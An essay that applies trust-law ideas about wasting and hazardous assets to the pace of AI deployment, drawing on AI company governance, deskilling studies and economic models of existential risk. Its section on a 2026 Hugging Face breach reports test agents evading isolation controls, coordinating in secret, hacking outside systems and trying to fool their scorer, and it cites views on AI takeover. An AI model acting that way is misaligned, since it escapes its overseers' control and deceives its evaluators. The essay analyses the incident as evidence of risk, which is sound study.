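Since October 2025, OpenAI's business has been a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must consider a stated public benefit as well as shareholders' returns. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints all the corporation's directors and can replace them at any time. Both the Foundation and the corporation have the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most human work) benefits all of humanity.

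Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the Foundation's directors owe fiduciary duties to the Foundation, its mission and its "public beneficiaries". On safety and security issues, the memorandum requires the corporation's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Delaware's Attorney General secured the same condition (Delaware News, 2025). The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally requested a delay, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the restructuring.

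Investors therefore no longer count as beneficiaries on questions of safety. But the memorandum contains no rule for choosing between the remaining beneficiaries. "All of humanity" can include later generations, and no clause distinguishes them from people alive now. A director could claim to be loyal to the mission whether they released a system early for the sake of patients or held it back for the sake of those patients' grandchildren.

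The boundary of "safety and security" matters because outside it the corporation's directors may weigh profit against the mission. *Not For Private Gain* complains that OpenAI has not publicly explained where that boundary lies. Most of the directors also have to apply both standards. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the corporation's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company's first year under the agreement. The second director to sit only on the Foundation's board, Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026.

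Members of the public cannot enforce the memorandum, which applies only to its parties. The Attorney General supervises charitable assets on behalf of the people of California, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute. Public officials normally act for a charity's beneficiaries in this way because nobody can list them all. But present voters elect those officials, so later generations depend on representatives they had no part in choosing.

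Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. It explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that its directors should balance stockholders' financial interests against its public benefit purpose. The document does not describe a separate rule for safety decisions like the one at OpenAI. Under Delaware's corporation statute, directors of such a company owe no duty to a person merely because she has an interest in the public benefit, and only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue over how the directors balance these interests.

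Anthropic has an actual trust above its board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees with no financial interest in the company, and it elects a majority of the directors. But it is a "purpose trust" under Delaware law, so the trustees manage it to achieve a purpose rather than to benefit particular people (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). It therefore has no life tenant and no remainderman for the trustees to treat impartially. Crawford (2026), in *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem*, argues that the law required beneficiaries mainly so that someone could monitor the trustee and enforce the trust, and that purpose trusts concentrate discretion in the trustees. OpenAI's charity is closer to a family trust in this respect, because its directors at least owe duties to the public.

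The trustees also share control with Anthropic's founders. The company filed for a stock market listing in October 2026, and IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that a company owned by the seven founders will have 50.1 per cent of the votes on most stockholder matters. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the Trust if employees vote with them. The Trust would gain control once enough founders had left. A draft of the filing, seen by Reuters and reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", but being called stewards does not give later generations a right to sue them.

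## Does fast AI deployment use up something that later people need?

The children lose their capital on the shop lease even if the trustee makes no mistakes, because the receipts stop on a known date. If fast deployment were a wasting asset of this kind, a critic could object to it without showing that a catastrophe is likely.

American states still define wasting assets by statute, because a trustee has to know how much of each receipt to credit to capital. Section 16349 of the California Probate Code uses the term "liquidating asset" for one that will lose some or all of its value because it "is expected to produce receipts for a limited time", such as a lease, patent, copyright or royalty right. The Kansas Legislature's *Uniform Fiduciary Income and Principal Act* (2023) has the same wording. Shares in a badly run brewery may become worthless, but they are not a liquidating asset because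 they have no expiry date.

Frontier models and the chips that run them pass this test easily. Like the shop lease, a chip earns money for only a few years, until newer chips make it no longer worth the electricity to run. A model earns money only until customers move to a better or cheaper one.

But the loss falls on the developer and its investors, who can allow for it in their prices. People in 2076 will not need a chip made in 2026. They might have been better off if the money had gone into something durable, such as a railway, but that objection applies to every short-lived investment.

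Useful knowledge does not meet the test for a wasting asset. A drug patent is a liquidating asset because its owner's receipts fall when it expires. But the formula still works after that, and more people can afford the drug. The same is true of treatments that AI helps to discover.

Much of what people gain from AI deployment can last indefinitely, so deployment as a whole is not a liquidating asset. It might still use up something else, as a factory can run for a century while emptying the aquifer beneath it. It would most likely use up human skill, the training of future experts, the public stock of written knowledge, or the time available to prepare for more dangerous systems.

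### Human skill

People may lose a skill when a machine helps them exercise it. This would matter most for the skills people need to notice and correct an AI system's mistakes, because the ability to correct mistakes is part of the capital.

Some of the most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied four Polish centres that began using such software routinely. They compared procedures done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures before and in 22.4 per cent of 648 procedures after.

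A fall of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients. But the procedures were not randomly assigned, and *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the season, a different mix of patients or some other trend could explain the change. The review found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill.

A Norwegian trial has since produced a different result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI software, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. They measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among the less experienced doctors, this rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the software and was 36.3 per cent after its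 removal. The experienced doctors' rates in the three phases were 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 per cent. Neither group's rate in the last phase differed significantly from its rate in the first.

Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using the software. Their trial cannot confirm this, because they did not measure unassisted work during the AI phase, when a temporary dip could have occurred. The trial was also too small to exclude a modest lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 24 per cent lower to 12 per cent higher odds of finding a polyp. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 20 procedures in the last phase.

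The evidence does not show that doctors who already have the skill lose it permanently. A doctor who is out of practice can practise again. The problem may be harder to fix for people who never acquire the skill, and a randomised trial of programmers is relevant to this.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers and gave them up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a software library they had never used. Half could use an AI assistant that was able to write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without using AI. The group with the assistant did not finish the tasks significantly faster, and it scored 4.15 points lower on the quiz on average, out of 27, a gap the researchers report as 17 per cent.

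The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person needs to check a machine's work. Shen and Tamkin think programmers learned this skill by making mistakes. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Four programmers who had it write all the code averaged 39 per cent on the quiz, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 per cent and took just two and a half minutes longer. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own methods, so the more curious ones might have scored better anyway. The session lasted about an hour, and nobody retested the programmers. The experiment shows that people can finish a task with AI and learn less from it, but not how much skill a profession would lose over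 years. The researchers, one an Anthropic employee and the other a fellow on an Anthropic programme, expect a larger effect from AI agents that write code with less human involvement.

Other trials also suggest that the tool's design matters. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one with about a thousand school pupils, in which a basic GPT-4 tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48 per cent but lowered scores in a later exam without AI by 17 per cent. In another, with 968 participants, people practised empathic communication themselves while the AI assessed and guided them, and improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures.

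Slower release would therefore be a clumsy way to protect skill. It would delay both the harm from badly designed tools and the benefit from tools that teach. A hospital that wants its doctors to stay in practice can have them do some procedures without AI, however quickly developers release new systems.

### The training of future experts

Practice of this kind only helps people who have the job. Most of the experts of 2045 are beginners now, and if firms give beginners' work to AI systems, fewer people will start in the job.

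Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, examined American payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. They divided occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or perform. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three. The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025.

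Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the researchers found no sign of widespread job losses. Employers have mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them. As one would expect if AI were the cause, the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and are absent where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

But Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that it is. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and when the researchers adjusted for this, their estimate of the gap between the most and least exposed groups fell from about 18 percentage points to 9. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 2 points in a national survey, compared with 13 in the payroll data.

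Remote work is the main rival explanation. Beginners need supervision and learn from colleagues, and both are harder at a distance, so firms whose staff work from home may prefer to hire experienced people. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, tested this with records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in four countries. The two effects are hard to separate because the occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones that people can do from home. High exposure to either one, considered alone, predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the share of new hires going to junior workers by 2025. When the researchers considered both together, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

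The timing also suggests that AI is not the only cause. The relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released (*Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, Forked Lightning newsletter). Joshua Mask (2026), an economist at Temple University, also found no consistent harm to new workers in occupations exposed to AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that adjusting for remote work reduces their estimate only from 18 to 15 points, and that the gap also appears in jobs people cannot do from home. When they followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a decline. They attribute the disagreement to the data, since they have payroll records with workers' ages and the other team relied on online CVs and advertisements. The evidence is consistent with both AI and remote work playing a part. AI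 cannot explain a decline that began before firms had it, but the gap has kept widening into 2026, long after most firms changed their rules on working from home.

Even if AI is responsible, the loss would build up slowly. Suppose a profession has 40,000 members, each working for 40 years, and takes in 1,000 beginners a year. If it takes in a fifth fewer for ten years, it will be short of 2,000 people, or 5 per cent. The young people it turned away may never recover their careers, which is a serious harm to people alive now. But the profession can train more beginners later because it still has 38,000 members to teach them. If it took in nobody for 40 years, the last member would retire, and later people would have to rebuild the skill from books and recordings.

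Slower release would help only to the extent that AI, rather than remote work, caused the decline. A government or a profession could also pay firms to train beginners, which would address either cause. The steward would still have to make sure that someone paid for the training, since each firm has a reason to leave that cost to its competitors.

### Public knowledge

Volunteers have written a large stock of knowledge that anyone can read, such as Wikipedia articles and answers to programmers' questions on Stack Overflow. Training a model on these pages leaves them in place, so it does not use up the existing stock.

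The stock could still go out of date, because software changes and someone has to write down how the new version works. If a programmer asks a chatbot instead of Stack Overflow, she may get a good answer, but the next person with the same problem cannot find that answer and no expert can correct it. Public questions are also a useful record, as when Shen and Tamkin used the number of Stack Overflow questions to judge how well known the library in their study was.

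The number of posts on a site could fall without slowing the growth of public knowledge. Suppose a site receives 1,000 questions a day, of which 900 repeat earlier ones. If chatbots answer the repeats, the site could lose 90% of its questions while the stock of knowledge grows as fast as before. Growth would slow if the 100 new questions also disappeared, or if the volunteers who answer them left because the site had become too quiet. A study of depletion would therefore need to count new problems solved in public, or check how quickly editors update articles.

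Much of this loss could be reversed. People can write down a solution later if someone still knows it, and AI developers could publish useful answers with their users' consent. Rebuilding a community of volunteers is harder than rewriting a page. Slower release would give these sites more time to adapt, but it would not by itself give people a reason to post in public once they could get a good answer privately.

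### Time to prepare

Some future AI systems may be safe only if people have prepared for them, for example by learning to detect dangerous behaviour or by passing laws that let someone stop a release. If so, the years before such a system arrives are a resource, and later people depend on how well people alive today use them.

Suppose the preparation would take ten years at its present pace. If developers release their systems slowly, the dangerous system arrives in eight years, with a fifth of the work undone. If they release them fast, it arrives in five years, with half of the work undone. Fast release gives people alive now the benefits of AI sooner, but later people inherit a world less prepared for the dangerous system.

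This argument assumes that releasing a system brings the dangerous one closer, perhaps because sales pay for more chips or push competitors to hurry. Otherwise, holding back a release saves no time. Even if releases do speed things up, one developer's restraint may save very little time if the others carry on. The argument also assumes that people will use the extra years to prepare, and that they couldn't simply do that preparation faster later.

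Supporters of fast deployment can answer that release speeds up the preparation. Users find faults that testers missed, revenue pays for safety research, and researchers can study real systems instead of imagined ones. In the example, fast release would not reduce the amount of preparation done if it made the work at least 60 per cent faster, because five years at 1.6 times the old pace achieve as much as eight years at the old pace.

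This reply is partly right, because researchers could not have discovered how AI affects doctors' unassisted work if no hospital had used it. But learning from deployment also takes time. Pedersen and colleagues began their trial in November 2021 and published it in June 2026, and more than three years after ChatGPT's release, economists still disagree about whether AI is keeping young people out of work. Faster releases give researchers more to study but don't shorten a three-year trial, and by the time researchers publish, people may be using quite different systems.

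Money speeds up some kinds of preparation more than others. A developer can use the revenue from a release to hire more safety researchers, and AI systems may do part of the research. Legislation is harder to speed up. Abolishing the duty to convert was uncontroversial, yet it took nine years from the Law Commission's consultation paper. Parliament can act much faster in an emergency, but it is unlikely to do so for a danger that has not yet appeared. The 60 per cent in the example is therefore more plausible for technical research than for law, and a society with only one of the two might still be unprepared.

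Preparation time comes closest to the statutory definition. Each year it yields another year of research and lawmaking, until the dangerous system arrives. Like the lease, it runs down whether or not anyone uses it, so waiting doesn't help if nobody prepares. Deploying fast would then be like giving up the last three years of a lease for cash. The comparison is not exact, because a lease states its expiry date, whereas nobody knows when the dangerous system will arrive, or whether one will.

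Skills, professions and public knowledge do not fit the definition, because people can maintain them indefinitely. A life tenant can live in a house for decades and still leave it sound for the children if somebody pays for repairs. Similarly, a steward can arrange for training or the publication of useful answers without delaying a release. Lost preparation time is different because a steward can make up for it only by preparing faster, and some of the work may not go faster however much he spends.

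## Could fast AI deployment destroy the capital?

A lease is certain to run out, but an unsecured loan to a trading company might be repaid in full, so a trustee who calls the loan hazardous is making a judgement about risk. Three features of the loan support that judgement. It pays 12 per cent when a safe investment pays 4, so the widow receives more than a fair yield. There is a serious chance that the children's capital will be lost. The company pays the extra 8 per cent only because it might fail.

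The link between the high rent and the hazard matters because it determines whether the trustee can remove the hazard and keep the rent. If a house commands a high rent because it is next to a station, but has faulty wiring, the trustee can repair the wiring and keep the rent, so he has no reason to sell. The firework maker pays a high rent because no other landlord will accept his explosives, so the trustee would lose the tenant by banning them.

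AI has no market rate of interest, but a steward can define the fair yield as what people would get from the safest practical way of providing the same service. If a hospital could have a diagnostic system today or a better-tested one in two years, the extra income from deploying now is two years of earlier diagnoses. The capital is still humanity's survival and its ability to correct mistakes.

### Four kinds of deployment

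The old rule applied to each asset separately, so a trustee who had to sell a risky loan could keep the government bonds in the same estate. A steward should likewise judge each AI deployment separately, because software that marks growths on a colonoscopy screen has little in common with an agent, which carries out long tasks by itself. The worst losses in the table are judgements about what could happen, not forecasts.

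| Deployment | Worst loss | Can people reverse it? | Who bears it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow medical model | Missed cancers at every hospital with a faulty version | Hospitals can switch it off, though some patients will have died | Patients alive now |
| General assistant | Help for someone planning a mass killing | The developer can withdraw the service but not the answers | Mostly people alive now |
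| Agent working for long periods with internet access | Attacks on systems that people depend on; at the extreme, loss of human control | Only if its operators notice in time and can still stop it | People who never used it; at the extreme, later generations |
| Published weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of a highly capable system | Any of these losses, caused by anyone with a copy | Nobody can recall the copies | Everyone, including later generations |

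The medical model is not a hazardous asset in this sense. A faulty version could harm thousands of patients, which is a good reason to test it. But hospitals could return to the old procedure, and humanity's prospects would be intact.

A general assistant could cause much worse harm, but most of its benefit comes from uses that have little to do with the danger. Few of the people who ask it about tax or homework want to know how to grow a pathogen. If a developer can reliably block questions about pathogens, doing so gives up very little of the benefit, just as the trustee gives up very little income when he repairs the wiring.

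The saving and the danger are much more closely linked for the agent. A firm pays for an agent because nobody has to approve each step, and for the same reason nobody may notice when a step goes wrong. If an employee checked everything the agent did, the danger would fall, but the firm would lose most of the saving. Automatic monitoring could weaken this link if it were as reliable as a person and much faster.

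Publishing a model's weights lets a university or a small firm adapt the model without asking permission. It also stops one company from controlling access, which may help preserve people's ability to correct mistakes. But the developer cannot withhold published weights from criminals, who can remove the model's safeguards. This hardly matters for a weak model, but when a model is highly capable, giving up control of it produces both the income and the danger.

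### The breach of Hugging Face

The most detailed evidence about agents comes from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, where they obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI says the breach did not affect its customers' data or its products.

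Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 took part in the attack. Many had impossible tasks, and the main aim of the attack seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task but joined in anyway.

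Counting agents as separate risks can understate the danger when they can communicate. At the height of the attack, 533 agents were active on the shared message board. If each had had an independent 1 per cent chance of joining, about five would have joined, but more than 90 per cent did. OpenAI had set up separate tests, but they failed together once the agents could communicate, so diversification would not have helped.

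OpenAI was also slow to notice, and an operator who can switch off an agent still needs to know there is a reason to do so. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related fault in early July did not understand how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs. The agents set up a new message board on 8 July, but OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the breach.

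The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so no customer had received any income from it. A hazardous asset can destroy capital before it earns anything, just as a firework maker's powder can burn down the street before he has paid any rent. A steward who examined only finished products would have missed this model.

The breach shows that capable agents can defeat barriers and act together in ways their developer did not intend, but it does not measure the chance of extinction. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for the tests, and people could repair the damage by changing passwords and rebuilding servers. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also notes that OpenAI asked the outside researchers to look only at 7 to 13 July, so they did not examine the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

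A permanent catastrophe would also require several things that did not happen in July. Suppose agents would have to escape, stay hidden, and then gain control of something people cannot do without. If a steward had put the chances of these steps at 10, 1 and 10 per cent, the overall risk would have been 0.01 per cent. Raising the chance of escape to 90 per cent after the breach would bring it to 0.09 per cent. If the steward had instead put each of the later two steps at 50 per cent, the same revision would raise the overall risk from 2.5 to 22.5 per cent. The breach is a good reason to raise an earlier estimate, but it leaves the later steps almost as uncertain as before.

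Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, gave a more alarming personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover, compared with the simpler cheating of six months earlier. This is a judgement about how far AI behaviour has moved towards a takeover, not a 50 per cent probability of one. She also expected that within six months agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" and expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon. If so, the next developer to face this problem may be unable to withdraw the model.

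### What experts believe

Estimates of the overall risk are judgements, and they differ enormously. At the high end, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe in a worked example. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) adopts that figure for an economic model. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control, so it would destroy the capital even if people survived. The figure covers about 18 months at full speed, from when AI fully automates software engineering to when it outperforms top experts at almost every mental task. It therefore assumes that AI gets that far.

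The same group proposes limiting each leading company to, for example, a 1 per cent existential risk per month. A company that stayed at this limit for a year would run a risk of about 11 per cent, and the combined risk from three such companies would be about 30 per cent.

Others think the danger is small or manageable. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyse guests' arguments on a popular technology podcast. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that gradual development and countermeasures can keep the risks under control. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that nobody can control superintelligence permanently. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, so these counts are weak evidence of how common each view is.

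The analysis is more useful for explaining why the guests disagree. LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. More evidence could in principle settle these questions, but a steward has to decide before it arrives.

The steward should weight each estimate by his confidence in it, rather than simply pick the one he finds most convincing. Suppose he gives 90 per cent weight to an estimate of 0.1 per cent and 10 per cent weight to the estimate of 75 per cent. His own estimate should then be about 7.6 per cent, which is a serious risk even though almost all of it comes from the view he thinks is probably wrong. This reasoning can be abused, since anyone can invent a frightening number, so the 10 per cent weight needs support from evidence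 such as the July breach.

### How much risk would faster growth justify?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones examines how large a risk of extinction society should accept in return for faster growth. In his simplest model, society decides how many years to run a powerful AI. There is no growth without the AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. Jones chose the 1 per cent only as an illustration. If people survive, they keep the higher consumption for ever.

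Let c be consumption per person, with today's American average set at 1, and let u(c) be how good a year of life is at that level, with death counting as zero. Society should choose the number of years T that makes

e^(−0.01T) × u(e^(0.1T))

as large as possible. The first factor is the chance of survival and the second is the value of a year to the survivors. The best time to stop is when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which here is 10. For an average American today, Jones puts that value at about 6, because economists value a year of life at about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000.

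How long to run the AI then depends on how quickly life becomes more valuable as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, u(c) = 6 + ln c, a year of life is worth 6 at today's consumption and 10 at about 55 times that. Reaching that level takes 40 years, during which the chance of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 per cent. The gamble looks worthwhile because each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to u, however rich people already are. A 67 per cent chance of 10 is worth 6.7, compared with 6 today.

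Small changes in the assumptions reverse this result. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the growth rate divided by the risk is only 5, so society should not run the AI at all. People who consume less than about 37 per cent of the American average would still gain from running it, because by this formula a year of life is worth less to them than five years of their consumption. Jones therefore expects poorer people to accept more risk than richer ones.

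Stronger risk aversion means extra consumption loses value faster. Jones measures risk aversion with a parameter γ, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. If γ is 2, the formula becomes u(c) = 7 − 1/c. The first doubling of consumption adds 0.5 to u, the next adds 0.25, and no amount of wealth can raise u above 7. Society should then stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4 per cent. If γ is 3, the total risk is about 2 per cent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly finds that a planner with γ above 1 should tolerate very little existential risk, however much AI speeds up growth.

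Jones's second model replaces the yearly danger with a single risk at the moment of adoption. Society either adopts AI or grows at 2 per cent for ever without it. The table shows the largest risk worth taking.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
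| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Longer lives make so much difference because they are not subject to the same diminishing returns as wealth. When γ is 2, even infinite wealth can raise the value of a year of life by only a sixth, from 6 to 7. Halving the death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year doubles average life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The steward's estimate of 7.6 per cent would be too high if AI brought only wealth and γ was 2 or more, but acceptable if AI also halved the death rate.

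The one-in-three result does not count the interests of future generations separately. Everyone who ever lives shares both the risk and the higher consumption, so population and the weight given to the future cancel out of the calculation, and a steward would get the same answer whether he cared about ten more generations or none. A trust is a harder case because the widow and her children do not share the gains and losses in this way.

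The second model does count later people, but gives them little weight. If the death rate doesn't change, Jones discounts the future at an effective 2 per cent a year. Everything beyond the next century then makes up only about 14 per cent of the total, assuming life stays equally good. He also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as equivalent to the death of 10 per cent of the population. Each person alive now has the same chance of dying in both cases, but the difference for later generations is enormous because humanity can recover from losing 10 per cent of its population. Jones acknowledges that many people would not treat the two alike and that this could justify more caution.

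When Jones gives the future more weight and γ is 2, the largest acceptable risk in exchange for infinite consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91 per cent. Concern for later generations then seems to favour accepting a very large risk, because they would also gain from longer lives.

This conclusion assumes that society must choose between adopting AI now and never adopting it. If society only delays, people born in 2130 can still have the longer lives, as in the earlier example of the cancer treatment. Jones notes that delay may be best while the risk can still fall. On his figures, if the cutoff is 29 per cent, as in one case in the table, and the actual risk is 20 per cent, adopting AI at once is better than never adopting it. But waiting ten years is better still if the delay brings the risk below about 17 per cent.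 The cutoffs therefore justify fast deployment only if waiting would do little to reduce the risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has also modelled this question of timing.

### Could speed itself protect later generations?

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner argue that faster technological progress may reduce total risk. They assume that the danger in any year depends on the technology people have. The chance of long-run survival is e^(−X), where X is the sum of the yearly risks, so spending less time at dangerous levels of technology improves that chance.

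Suppose the world faces a 0.2 per cent yearly risk of destruction for the next 50 years, then a 1 per cent yearly risk for another 50, and is safe after that. The chance of surviving both stages is about 55 per cent. If all technology advanced twice as fast, each stage would last 25 years and the chance would be 74 per cent. The more dangerous stage would arrive sooner, so people might think speed had made things worse. If all progress stopped during the milder stage, the chance of lasting a thousand years would be only 14 per cent.

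Trammell and Aschenbrenner also explain why a safer period might follow. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so they become willing to spend more on safety. The yearly risk may therefore rise at first and then fall. This argument relies on the same falling value of extra consumption that makes Jones's planner cautious. But the benefit of speed can be modest. In one of their numerical examples, skipping ten years of technological development raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, from about 65 per cent.

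Their argument requires the yearly risk of catastrophe to fall towards zero. Otherwise catastrophe is certain eventually, and a temporary burst of speed cannot prevent it. The argument also requires protective technologies and laws to speed up along with dangerous technologies. Suppose a dangerous AI system will arrive in 20 years and adequate protection in 30, with a 1 per cent yearly risk in between. The total risk is about 10 per cent. If faster deployment brings the system forward by ten years but does not bring the protection forward, the total rises to about 18 per cent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a mathematical example in which speeding up technology without speeding up safety policy reduces the chance of survival to zero.

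Moving faster does not reduce a risk that comes from taking each new step. Ten new generations of AI that each carry a 1 per cent risk leave a 90 per cent chance of survival whether developers release them over five years or ten. If rushing doubles the risk of each step, the chance falls to 82 per cent. A later version of the argument, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), concludes that the safest rate of growth is typically above zero and may be high. But according to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), growth can be too fast when running experiments faster makes each one more dangerous. The argument therefore counts against stopping for ever, but it does not show that the fastest possible pace is safest.

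Slowing down does not automatically help either. Gan points out that it adds months of exposure to existing systems and lowers the risk of each new step only if safety research makes that step safer. In Gan's scenario, which starts from the 75 per cent figure, doing safety research first can reduce the risk to 8 per cent. This assumes that the research reaches a minimum level of productivity, but nobody has measured how productive it is.

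Trammell and Aschenbrenner's more optimistic results also assume that policymakers respond well to danger. They acknowledge that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse the conclusion. Competition makes such a failure more plausible, since each developer gains from being first while much of the risk falls on others. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that the risk depends on market structure and institutions as well as on the technology. OpenAI's missed warnings are a small example of an imperfect response, although the company strengthened its safeguards after the breach.

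Even if all its assumptions hold, the argument is about the general pace of technology, not the particular deployments that the hazardous-asset test covers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies, and that promoting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce risk more than changing the pace of all research. A steward who accepts their argument could therefore release medical models quickly and still refuse to publish the weights of a system that nobody could withdraw once it was released.

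## What does the rule owe to people alive now?

The rule that protects the children from the ten-year lease also protects the widow from property that pays her too little. If a trustee keeps an asset that earns nothing now because it will be worth more later, the children gain from the wait and the widow goes without income. The trustee must then either sell the asset and buy one that pays her, or compensate her for the delay.

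Similarly, when a steward holds back a useful AI system, people alive now go without treatments and cheaper services, while later generations inherit a safer world. The rule therefore gives people alive now a claim against unnecessary delay.

### Property that pays nothing yet

Suppose the husband's estate includes an insurance policy on his brother's life, which will pay £30,000 when the brother dies and nothing until then. The trustee could sell the policy at once, but the Law Commission notes that waiting is usually better financially. If the brother dies after three years and the whole £30,000 counts as capital, the widow will have had no income from the policy, although an immediate sale would have given her some.

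The rule in *Re Earl of Chesterfield's Trusts* (1883) corrects this. The trustee works out what sum, invested at 4 per cent compound interest when the trust began, would have grown to £30,000. That sum is capital, and the rest is income. Leaving tax aside, the calculation is

£30,000 ÷ 1.04³ = £26,669.89.

The widow therefore receives £3,330.11 when the policy pays out. (The Law Commission, whose example this is, misprints the capital as £26,699.89.) The trustee may wait, but her share grows the longer he does. If the brother had lived for another twenty years instead of three, the capital would have been about £13,692 and her share about £16,308.

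Judges also protected the life tenant when an unsuitable asset paid some income, but less than the 4 per cent they usually allowed her. In *Re Fawcett* (1940), Mr Justice Farwell held that the trustee could make up the shortfall from later surplus income or from the proceeds when he sold the asset, but not from the rest of the capital. She could therefore expect roughly 4 per cent from a poor investment, the same rate that limited what she could take from a lease.

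Both rules divide money after a justified delay. A trustee who should not have waited has committed a breach of trust, and the life tenant may have other remedies. *Trust Administration*, a comment in the Michigan Law Review, examines these remedies as well as apportionment.

### Re Smith

A sound investment that pays some income can also be unfair to the life tenant. In *Re Smith*, an Ontario case reported in 1971, a man had put shares in the Imperial Oil Company into a trust with his mother as life tenant. The capital would return to him at her death, or go to her if she outlived him. The shares rose in value but paid little compared with bonds or mortgages. When the trustees asked the son about the investment, he told them not to sell, and they kept the shares.

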